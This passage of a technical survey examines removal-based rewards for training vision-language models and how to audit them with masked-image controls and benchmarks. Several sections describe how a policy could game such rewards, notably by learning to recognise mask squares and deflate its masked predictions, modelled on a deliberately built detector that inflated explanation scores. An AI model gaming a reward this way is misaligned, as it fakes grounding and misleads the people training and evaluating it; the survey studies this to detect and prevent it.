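| Remedy | Effect on collapse | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty for drifting from the original model | Prevented | 60.4% |
| Entropy penalty with the original image | Prevented | 61.1% |
| Entropy penalty with the masked image | Delayed | – |
| Both entropy penalties | Prevented | 61.7% |

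The two entropy penalties together, called the double entropy loss, did best. The stronger drift penalty probably did worst of the three successful remedies because it also holds back useful changes. Even the double penalty didn't fix a run with a weight of 0.04.

### What an entropy penalty leaves possible

An entropy penalty discourages the model from spreading its probability over many tokens, but it doesn't require the prediction to be sensible. Suppose the model gives "green" a probability of 0.8 when shown the photograph of the green apple, and compare three predictions it might make when a mask hides the apple.

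| Masked prediction | Probability of "green" | Entropy | Score of "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" 0.8, "green" 0.1, another colour 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| Almost everything spread over 1,000 other words | 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.68 |
| "Purple" 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 6.68 |

The penalty makes the scattered prediction expensive. But it favours "purple" even over the sensible guess, because a confident mistake has almost no entropy.

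PAPO's formula doesn't actually compute the entropy of the masked prediction. It uses the log-probability of the response that the model wrote with the full image. (The printed version also lacks a minus sign, without which the penalty would encourage higher entropy.) With the sign corrected, the masked half of the penalty averages to

$$H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)$$

where $p$ is the prediction with the full image, $q$ the masked one and $H$ the entropy. For the sensible guess in the table this is 0.64 + 1.46, or 2.10. So the masked half penalises the very divergence that the main term rewards, and "purple" would be expensive after all.

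The estimator determines which term has the stronger effect. The 7-billion-parameter run gives the penalty a weight of 0.05 and the divergence 0.02. At these weights, the penalty always outweighs the incentive to make a written token less likely under the mask if the run uses the standard estimator. With the printed estimator, the incentive is stronger once the token is more than 3.5 times as likely with the full image as with the masked one.

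All this assumes that the update can change the masked prediction. In the released program's default setting it can't, so the masked half of the penalty doesn't train the model. Penalising only the masked image should then have no effect, and the double penalty should perform like the penalty on the original image alone. The results would fit this, since the masked penalty alone failed to prevent collapse and the other two runs finished about half a point apart.

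### Putting a ceiling on the score

Another approach is to stop rewarding the gap once it is large enough. Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, compare each prediction with two altered images. One removes most of the information, by masking 80% of the patches or keeping only 30% of the picture. The other keeps it, for example by shifting the colours or rotating the picture slightly. If $D^-$ and $D^+$ are the KL divergences from the original prediction to these two, the loss for a token works out to

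$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{(D^+ - D^-)/\tau}\right)$$

with $\tau$ set to 0.1. Once $D^-$ exceeds $D^+$ by 0.5 nats, the loss is about 0.007 and can't fall below zero, so the model gains almost nothing by making its masked prediction still worse.

In a sweep on a small geometry dataset, accuracy was 37.5%, 38.6%, 37.0% and 35.2% at weights from 0.01 to 0.04, compared with 34.7% for GRPO. Too high a weight still lowers accuracy, but there was no collapse like PAPO's. The two sweeps aren't directly comparable because the losses are on different scales and the training data differ.

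Rezaei and colleagues also object that PAPO raises the divergence on wrong answers. If a model misreads a 50° label as 60°, the picture makes "60" more likely, and PAPO's estimator then raises its probability further. The accuracy reward works to lower it, so the two signals conflict. CPPO applies its loss only to responses with a positive advantage. In their ablation, applying the loss to all tokens raised GRPO's accuracy only from 34.7% to 35.0%. Limiting the loss to the half of the tokens whose entropy rose most under the strong corruption raised accuracy to 36.6%, and limiting it to successful responses as well raised accuracy to 38.6%. The last restriction gave the largest gain, but it might have given less if added first.

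### Recognising a corrupted input

Collapse is easy to notice because the responses turn to nonsense. It would be harder to notice a model that had learned to recognise the corruption, because it could raise its score while behaving normally on every ordinary input.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built such a system for text classifiers. They targeted comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two ERASER scores for highlighted words. Texts with the highlighted words deleted and texts made up only of those words both look different from normal texts. They trained a small language model to tell these cases apart and put it in front of an existing classifier.

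The system handles each input in one of three ways:

- On a normal text, it returns the original classifier's prediction.
- On highlighted words alone, it gives the label that those words came with a probability of 1.
- On a text without its highlighted words, it gives that label a probability of 0.

If the classifier is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are removed, the comprehensiveness score is 0.3. The added detector lowers the 40% to zero, which raises the score to 0.7.

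The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews for four ways of choosing the highlighted words. The classifier's F1 score on normal reviews was 92.4 in all four cases.

| Highlighted words | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the most attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, randomly chosen words scored higher than any real explanation method did without it, even though the detector classified only 85.0–93.7% of the film-review inputs correctly.

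A model trained on a removal-based term could learn this trick, because the same network processes normal and masked images, and black squares should be at least as easy to detect as missing words. If the gradient runs through the masked prediction, training rewards the model for giving its own answer a low probability whenever it detects the squares. Hsia and colleagues built their detector deliberately, whereas the model would have to learn the trick during training, but each small step towards it would raise the score.

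There seems to be no published case of a trained policy doing this. VIGIL comes closest. Its scores suggested a growing absent-state error, but they don't show that the model had learned to detect the blocked image. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since most papers publish accuracy on ordinary images, which this trick wouldn't affect.

In one test, Wang and colleagues attached pictures of pure noise to text-only exam questions, and PAPO did about as well as GRPO (40.7% and 39.3% for the smaller model, 50.6% and 50.8% for the larger). This is reassuring about uninformative pictures in general, but PAPO trains with black squares, so a model that had learned to react to them could still pass this test.

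### Rewarding fragile predictions

A prediction can also change under a mask because it changes under almost any alteration. Li and colleagues designed PRPO to separate such fragile tokens from well-grounded ones. They compute two KL divergences for each token. The first, $S_t$, compares the original image with a heavily masked one. The second, $S'_t$, compares it with a copy that has noise too faint for a person to see. They combine them as

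$$\mathrm{RVD}_t = S_t \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\left(1 - \frac{S'_t}{S_t + \eta}\right)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $\eta$ is a small constant. If $\eta$ is negligible, this is just $S_t - S'_t$, or zero when the faint noise has the larger effect.

An S-shaped curve then turns the result into a weight on the token's advantage:

$$w_t = 0.1 + \frac{3.9}{1 + e^{-2(\mathrm{RVD}_t - \mu)}}$$

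Li and colleagues set the threshold $\mu$ at the 25th percentile of the scores. For most tokens, neither change produces a divergence above 0.1, so $\mu$ is probably no higher than that. The following example uses invented divergences, with $\mu$ at 0.1 and $\eta$ at zero.

| Token | $S_t$ | $S'_t$ | RVD | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.87 |
| "60", which faint noise can change | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 2.05 |
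| "50", which faint noise hardly affects | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 3.73 |

With only the masked image for comparison, "60" and "50" would both get a weight of 3.78. The second comparison lowers the fragile token's weight to about that of a connecting word.

The example also shows that the curve doesn't bring the weights of uninformative tokens close to 0.1, which it is meant to do. RVD can't be negative, so with a threshold of 0.1 or less, no token gets a weight below about 1.86.

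On six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2% with RVD and 58.8% with plain KL divergence from the masked image. It averaged 59.2% with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed log 2. So a bounded measure recovers some of the gain without the faint noise. PRPO's lead over DAPO, which averaged 48.7%, is much larger, but we can conclude little from it because the DAPO scores match those of the run that collapsed in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

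The 1.4-point gain from filtering out fragile tokens is also hard to trust. Li and colleagues changed the curve's lower limit from 0.1 to 0.05 and 0.15. With a threshold of 0.1, this changes each weight by at most 1.5%, yet average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 61.9% to 60.0% and 58.4%, respectively. Unless they rescale the scores before applying the curve, this suggests that single runs can differ by more than 1.4 points.

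It also isn't clear that fragile tokens are bad. Li and colleagues found that fragile and stable tokens share most of their vocabulary, chiefly digits, point labels and words such as "angle". They take this as proof that the second comparison is necessary, because you can't tell from the word alone whether a token is fragile. But they don't report whether fragile tokens are wrong more often than stable ones. A token may be fragile because a label is small or blurred and the model can only just read it. Giving such tokens less weight would reduce training where the model most needs to improve its reading.

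The number of fragile tokens also depends on the strength of the noise. For faint noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average $S'_t$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so doubling $\sigma$ quadruples it. Li and colleagues choose a noise level that people can't see, but the model's reading may become unreliable at a different level.

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same two comparisons into the training objective. Their method, DVRP, rewards a model when its predictions diverge from those it makes on a masked image, and penalises it when they diverge from those it makes on a noisy one. It also penalises high entropy in the predictions on both altered images. They add this entropy penalty because a model could otherwise satisfy the noise term by making every prediction uniform. A model that made uniform predictions only under the mask would gain even more,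 since it would also raise the masking term.

Across ten general and medical benchmarks, Gao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 65.4% with GRPO, 68.1% with the masking term, 67.0% with the noise term and 69.7% with the full method. The noise term helps even without the masking term, so part of its benefit may come from ordinary robustness. On medical images, they had to use weaker noise and less masking to avoid destroying the fine details that matter for a diagnosis.

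PRPO, DVRP and CPPO all depend on the gap between the divergence caused by a large change to the input and the divergence caused by a small one. If a model becomes more sensitive to everything, both divergences rise and the gap may stay the same. But the small changes, faint noise and slight rotations, add no black squares, so a model that reacts specifically to the black squares in the mask raises only the first divergence. None of these methods therefore prevents a model from learning to recognise the mask.

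### Which uses of the score are most exposed

| Use of the score | What training can exploit |
|---|---|
| Term in the objective, with the absent state trainable | Everything above, including the masked prediction itself |
| Term in the objective, with the absent state held fixed during each update | Erratic or fragile predictions with the full image, with side effects on the masked one |
| Reward | Responses on which the two predictions already disagree |
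| Weight on tokens or responses | Very little, though a bad score still misdirects the updates |

Holding the absent state fixed removes the gradient through it, but the full-image and masked predictions still share parameters. An update that changes the full-image prediction can therefore also change the masked one.

When a score is used as a reward, no gradient flows through the masked prediction. Training favours responses that already have large scores, but it could still also favour a tendency to react to masks if some responses brought out that tendency more than others. Learning it this way is likely to be slower than following a gradient, because the model has to produce a high-scoring response by chance before training can reinforce it.

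Using the score as a weight creates much less incentive to inflate it. VPPO, from Huang and colleagues, increases both the reward for correct answers that depend on the image and the penalty for wrong ones that do. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, so if correct and wrong responses depend on the image equally, the two effects cancel and training doesn't push the score up on average. Errors in the score can still direct updates to the wrong tokens, as Feng's mismatched images probably did, but making those errors larger doesn't earn the model more reward.

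A frozen scorer, a separate model whose parameters stay fixed during training, offers more protection. The policy can't worsen the scorer's predictions or train it to react to masks. But the policy can still learn which outputs the scorer overrates if its reward depends on those outputs.

A second experiment by Hsia and colleagues shows how easy that can be. EVAL-X is a scorer trained on randomly masked texts to catch explanations that merely encode the label. For each film review, they took the classifier's label and highlighted words that were common in training reviews with that label, making no other use of the classifier. EVAL-X recovered the true label 83.7% of the time with ten highlighted words and 92.4% with 100, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. A drop of more than ten percentage points would have exposed the trick. With access to EVAL-X's weights, one well-chosen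 word is enough. Without access, four imitations trained on the same data could be used in its place, and the trick went undetected with 50 or more words.

Training a scorer on masked inputs, as EVAL-X was, doesn't by itself stop a policy from exploiting it. VC-OPD is the safest of these methods because its teacher is frozen and its student isn't rewarded for a larger score. But a frozen teacher also keeps its mistakes, so if it reacts badly to black squares, it misdirects the student throughout training.

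## Testing a removal-based reward before relying on it

Benchmark gains after training are not enough to judge a removal-based reward. Scores can rise for reasons unrelated to grounding, and some of the reward's worst effects may appear only on corrupted images. Testing the reward directly takes several steps, most of which need only extra scoring passes.

### Why higher accuracy isn't enough

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on geometry questions after replacing every training diagram with a grey canvas. Its accuracy on tests with real diagrams rose from 17.5% to 30.0%. Training with real diagrams raised it to 41.3%, so about half of the gain was possible without any diagrams in training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was nearly four fifths. The smaller model's share was still about half on questions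 where the original model already gave a readable answer, so better answer formatting doesn't explain the result.

Removing the test images doesn't expose the problem. The model trained on grey canvases improved very little when the test diagrams were missing too, so its improvement depended on having pictures in the test, even though it had trained without any.

Accuracy and grounding can also move in opposite directions. In two 400-step runs on real diagrams, the smaller model's benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Ye and colleagues also asked it to read the coordinates of named points in pairs of plots that differed in one fact. The share of pairs it read entirely correctly fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. In *H-GRPO* (2026), the version with the highest accuracy on a spatial benchmark was trained without a grounding reward, while another version was much better at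 locating the evidence.

Many benchmark questions don't need the image at all. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from 4,751 questions, at least one of five models still answered 2,190 of them (46%) correctly. Some of those answers were lucky guesses. If five models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one is right 76% of the time. Ye and colleagues correct for guessing with

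$$\rho = \frac{a_{\mathrm{blind}} - c}{a_{\mathrm{image}} - c}$$

where $a_{\mathrm{blind}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Before the correction, their untrained 3-billion-parameter model keeps 83% of its accuracy on the BLINK benchmark without images and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After it, the figures are 27% and 66%. A gain on those MathVerse questions is therefore much weaker evidence of better perception. A benchmark can avoid the problem, though. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without images passed only four of 522 tasks on all three attempts.

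### Check the absent state

Every score depends on what the model predicts when the evidence is missing, so that prediction is the first thing to check. Reading 50 responses written without the evidence should be enough to catch a model that usually refuses to answer or describes an imaginary picture. For questions that share a small set of answers, the model's average prediction should also be about the same with and without the evidence. But a model can pass both checks even if its predictions without the evidence differ from a properly weighted average of its predictions over the pictures that could have accompanied each question.

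Synthetic questions allow a direct comparison with that average. Ye and colleagues wrote a program that draws labelled points on a coordinate plane and asks questions such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point is. To estimate the absent-state error, a designer could draw 200 such plots, average the model's predictions for them, and measure the KL divergence between that average and the absent-state prediction. If the corruption leaves part of the plot visible, the 200 plots must match the visible part. A small error on coordinate plots wouldn't guarantee a small one on photographs, but a large error would be a clear warning.

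### Hide something irrelevant

The next step is to hide a region of the same size that is irrelevant to the answer. If this lowers the answer's probability as much as hiding the evidence does, the score mostly measures the effect of the mask itself. A better control region also contains something comparable to the evidence, such as a label for a different angle, because covering blank paper damages a diagram less than covering ink.

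*Evidence-RL* (2026) builds this control into the reward. The method replaces the image tokens in a region with the average of neighbouring tokens and measures the fall $s$ in the response's log-probability. It does this for a region that probably contains the evidence and for several others of the same area, then computes

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{evidence}} - \mathrm{mean}(s_{\mathrm{other}})}{\mathrm{sd}(s_{\mathrm{other}}) + \epsilon}\right)$$

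where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Any disturbance that is the same for every region cancels in the subtraction. The division has a drawback, however. Suppose hiding the evidence lowers the log-probability by only 0.02, while the other regions average zero with a standard deviation of 0.005. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, $m$ is already 0.999, close to its maximum of 1, although the answer hardly depends on the evidence.

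Researchers can run a similar control on training itself. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana (2026) rewarded a model for directing its attention to the non-white parts of physics pictures. Their reward scores attention rather than the effect of removing inputs, but the control would work for either. With the true mask of non-white pixels, average accuracy across three benchmarks was 11.5%. With a random mask of the same area it was 12.1%, and with random masks of three other sizes it was 11.4–11.5%. Without the attention reward, accuracy was 10.7%. Any gain from the reward apparently didn't depend on the mask's position.

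They also added noise to the attention map, which lowered accuracy to between 4.8% and 6.6%. They conclude that the reward has to reflect the model's real attention. But adding random noise to any reward can harm training, so this control is weaker evidence for their conclusion than the one with random masks.

One test of a removal-based reward is to train a model with masks over the evidence and a second model with the same masks moved to random places. If both models improve equally, the gain doesn't depend on removing the right evidence.

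### Increase the damage gradually

If an answer depends on the evidence, the score should grow as more of the evidence is removed. In the earlier example, where the answer "50" depended on a label inside a single patch, the average score was 1.73 with 60% of patches black. It should fall to about 0.58 at 20% and 0.14 at 5%. A model that reacts to the black squares themselves would already score high at 5%, because a 400-patch picture would almost certainly contain some. Faint noise like PRPO's should give a score close to zero.

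A mask becomes more conspicuous as it grows, so a gradual rise doesn't prove grounding. Repeating the test in the irrelevant region helps separate this effect from grounding.

Log-probabilities are better than accuracy for this test. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) found that removing a large share of the image tokens barely lowered accuracy on a hallucination benchmark, but the probability a model gave the correct answer could fall even when its answer stayed the same.

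A score that stays near zero could mean that the model ignores the evidence or that the corruption is too weak. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tried to distinguish these explanations. In a sample of 200 questions for Qwen3-VL-8B, the KL divergence was below 0.05 for about 42% of questions when the relevant region was blurred, but for only 6% when the whole picture was. Using 83 low-scoring questions, Zhang then trained a simple classifier on the output of each of six models' vision encoders. The classifiers distinguished blurred pictures from clean ones with 72–79% accuracy (guessing would give 50%), but the models' most likely next token changed in only 2–11% of these cases.

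The blur therefore reached the encoders. But detecting a blur is easier than recovering the detail it hides, so the result doesn't show that the encoders passed on the relevant detail and the language layers didn't use it. Zhang also chose these questions because their scores were low, so the predicted token was unlikely to change often.

### Try a second corruption

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, show how much a measurement can depend on the corruption. They damaged an image, restored the vision encoder's activity at one position to its original state, and measured how much of the lost similarity between image and text came back:

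$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\mathrm{patched}} - s_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{s_{\mathrm{clean}} - s_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

If the damage lowers the similarity from 0.30 to 0.20 and the restoration brings it back to 0.25, $\Gamma$ is 0.5.

With noise, the most influential position recovered 95% of the lost similarity in LLaVA-1.5 and 54% in Qwen-2.5. Blur reversed the order, with 64% for LLaVA-1.5 and 80% for Qwen-2.5. The noise results had standard deviations of 37 and 38 percentage points over ten runs, so chance may explain some of the reversal. With both corruptions, the most influential positions were seldom on the object that the text described. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't assume a single corruption is enough.

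Agreement on individual images can also be modest. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compares discarding tokens with adding noise as ways to decide whether a model relies more on the main object or on the rest of the picture. The two methods agreed on about 59% to 79% of images, depending on the model and measure, compared with the 50% expected from two coin flips.

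GRPO compares responses to the same question, so a designer can score eight responses to one question under two corruptions and compute the rank correlation between the scores. Agreement is more convincing if the corruptions have different weaknesses, as black patches and blocked attention do. The test should use questions where both corruptions hide the evidence, because otherwise the scores can disagree even if neither corruption is faulty. Blur, for example, removes a small label but leaves a large shape visible. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) has a useful set of conditions to choose from, including a grey canvas, shuffled patches, no image, and a similar image with a different answer.

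### A worked audit with invented numbers

Suppose a designer is choosing between two rewards for geometry questions. Both measure how far the answer's log-probability falls when black boxes cover the evidence in the picture. Reward A takes its probabilities from a frozen scorer trained on masked pictures, while reward B takes them from the model under training, which hasn't been trained on such pictures. On 200 questions, the designer hides either the label that gives the answer or an irrelevant label of the same size. All the numbers here are invented.

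| Corruption | A, relevant label | A, irrelevant label | B, relevant label | B, irrelevant label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 2.4 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Blur | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Average of neighbouring tokens | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Hiding the evidence contributes more to A's score than to B's, although the scores for a black box over the relevant label would, on their own, favor B (4.1 against 2.4). B still scores 3.3 when the box covers the wrong label, so hiding the evidence accounts for only 0.8 of its 4.1. For A, it accounts for 2.2 of 2.4. With the other two corruptions, the difference between covering the relevant label and the wrong one is about 2 for A and 0.2 for B. Barely visible noise over the whole picture gives 0.05 for A and 0.8 for B, so B also reacts to changes that hide nothing.

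The networks' predictions with the label hidden explain the black-box scores. On a typical question, both networks give "50" a probability of 0.9 when they see the full picture. When a black box hides the label, A's network spreads its prediction over plausible angles and gives "50" a probability of 0.08. B's network gives "50" a probability of 0.015 and puts most of the rest on a response saying the diagram is unreadable.

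The designer then blackens 5%, 20% and 60% of patches at random. A's average scores are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5, while B's are 3.0, 3.2 and 3.7. When the designer scores eight responses to each question under all three corruptions, the average rank correlation is 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B.

Reward A passes and reward B fails. Real results will often be less clear, and there are no agreed pass marks, so it's best to choose some before looking at the data. Subtracting the irrelevant-label score from B would remove much of the error on average, but the result would be a small difference between two large and probably noisy numbers. A pass applies only to the networks in the audit, and training changes the policy, so the designer should repeat the audit on saved copies of the model during the run.

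### After training, test with complete pictures

A model trained with black patches needs a test that doesn't use them. *VisualFLIP* suits this purpose because both pictures in each of its 687 pairs are complete. Each pair has one question, whose answer differs between the two pictures. A program drew 515 of the pairs, and an image generator made the other 172 by editing existing maths pictures. The edits change a count, an attribute such as a printed value, a position, or a visible rule such as the angle of a mirror.

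Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model answers both pictures correctly. The collapse rate is the share of pairs for which it gives the same answer to both pictures, counting only pairs where it gets at least one right. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a model gets both pictures right in 40, neither in 30, and exactly one in the other 30. If it gives the same answer to both pictures in 20 of the pairs where it gets exactly one right, its pair accuracy is 40% and its collapse rate is 20 out of 70, or 29%.

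The benchmark's authors tested 24 models in May 2026. These are some of the results.

| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2% | 53.0% |

Strong models mostly do well on both measures, but the measures can diverge, as they do for Kimi K2.6. Its low collapse rate may partly reflect unfinished responses, since an empty answer never counts as a repeat. Five models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that can crop or zoom into pictures did little better than the original, with pair accuracies of 7.1–10.6%. On some of the synthetic tasks, changing more of the relevant elements made collapse rarer, as the test of graded strength would predict.

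A model can also have a low collapse rate because its answers are unstable. To check this, VisualFLIP includes edits of the same size to irrelevant parts of the picture. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of relevant edits but only 2% of irrelevant ones. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 81% and 40%, which means many of its changes were unrelated to the evidence.

Some models were also tested with both pictures in one conversation. Qwen3.6-Plus stuck to its first answer in 39.2% of these cases, compared with its ordinary collapse rate of 6.8%, although the two measures have slightly different denominators. Tests of grounding should therefore show the two pictures in separate conversations, unless the aim is to test whether a model will revise an earlier answer.

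VisualFLIP isn't entirely independent of removal scores. It selected its real pictures by replacing each whole image with noise and dropping questions whose KL divergence was 0.1 or less, so a poorly chosen absent state could let through questions that don't need the image. It also relied on manual inspection alone to catch editing artefacts.

### VisualFLIP's masking reward

The exploratory reward from the same paper, which masks only the relevant region, ranks the eight responses to a question by their total KL divergence and gives each a bonus between −0.10 and +0.10 according to its rank. The bonus is too small to lift a wrong answer above a correct one, but ranking doesn't remove the advantage of longer responses.

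The authors trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10,000 examples for 2,000 steps. The table compares the result with GRPO that rewards only accuracy.

| Type of edit | Pair accuracy, GRPO | Pair accuracy, with masking reward | Collapse rate, GRPO | Collapse rate, with masking reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6.7% | 10.2% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Attribute | 16.4% | 17.8% | 50.4% | 45.3% |
| Position | 10.2% | 12.2% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
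| Rule | 15.4% | 14.4% | 32.6% | 32.9% |

The improvement in three of the four categories is encouraging because the test pictures have no masks, so merely reacting to masks wouldn't help. But the gains in pair accuracy are small, amounting to about five of 146 count pairs, four of 273 attribute pairs and three of 150 position pairs, with the totals inferred from the benchmark's percentages. Chance could explain these gains, since there was only one training run.

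The paper suggests that the reward failed on rules because a box around an object doesn't cover a rule. That is plausible, but the loss amounts to only about one pair. The published control with irrelevant edits covers five other models but not this one, so some of the fall in collapse may have come from less stable answers.

The mask might not hide enough of a region to measure how much the model depends on it. It replaces each pixel in the region with an equal mix of the original and random noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, black pixels end up between 0 and 0.5 and white ones between 0.5 and 1, so black print on white paper stays legible. Increasing the share of noise in steps would show whether the equal mix hides enough.

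### Pictures that contain no evidence

Wang and colleagues attached pictures of random noise to text-only questions to test for a different fault, paying attention to an image that contains no useful information. PAPO did about as well as GRPO on this test, and both scored far above the untrained models' 23.2% and 31.6%. But the test can't show how much the noise lowered either model's score, because there are no results for the same questions without a picture. Black squares, which PAPO uses to corrupt images, would also be more informative than noise.

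Training on images without evidence can show whether a model learned from its images. Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find points in coordinate plots, using ordinary rewards for correctness and format. After 30 steps, its accuracy on plots with more points than any in training rose from 42.5% to 74.0%. Training on grey canvases produced almost none of this gain in any of four repetitions, which is strong evidence that the gain came from the training images.

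The same control could expose a faulty removal-based reward. A plain grey canvas contains no evidence, so blackening some of its patches should not change the model's predictions. If the dependence score rises as the model trains on these canvases, the model is learning to react to the blackening.
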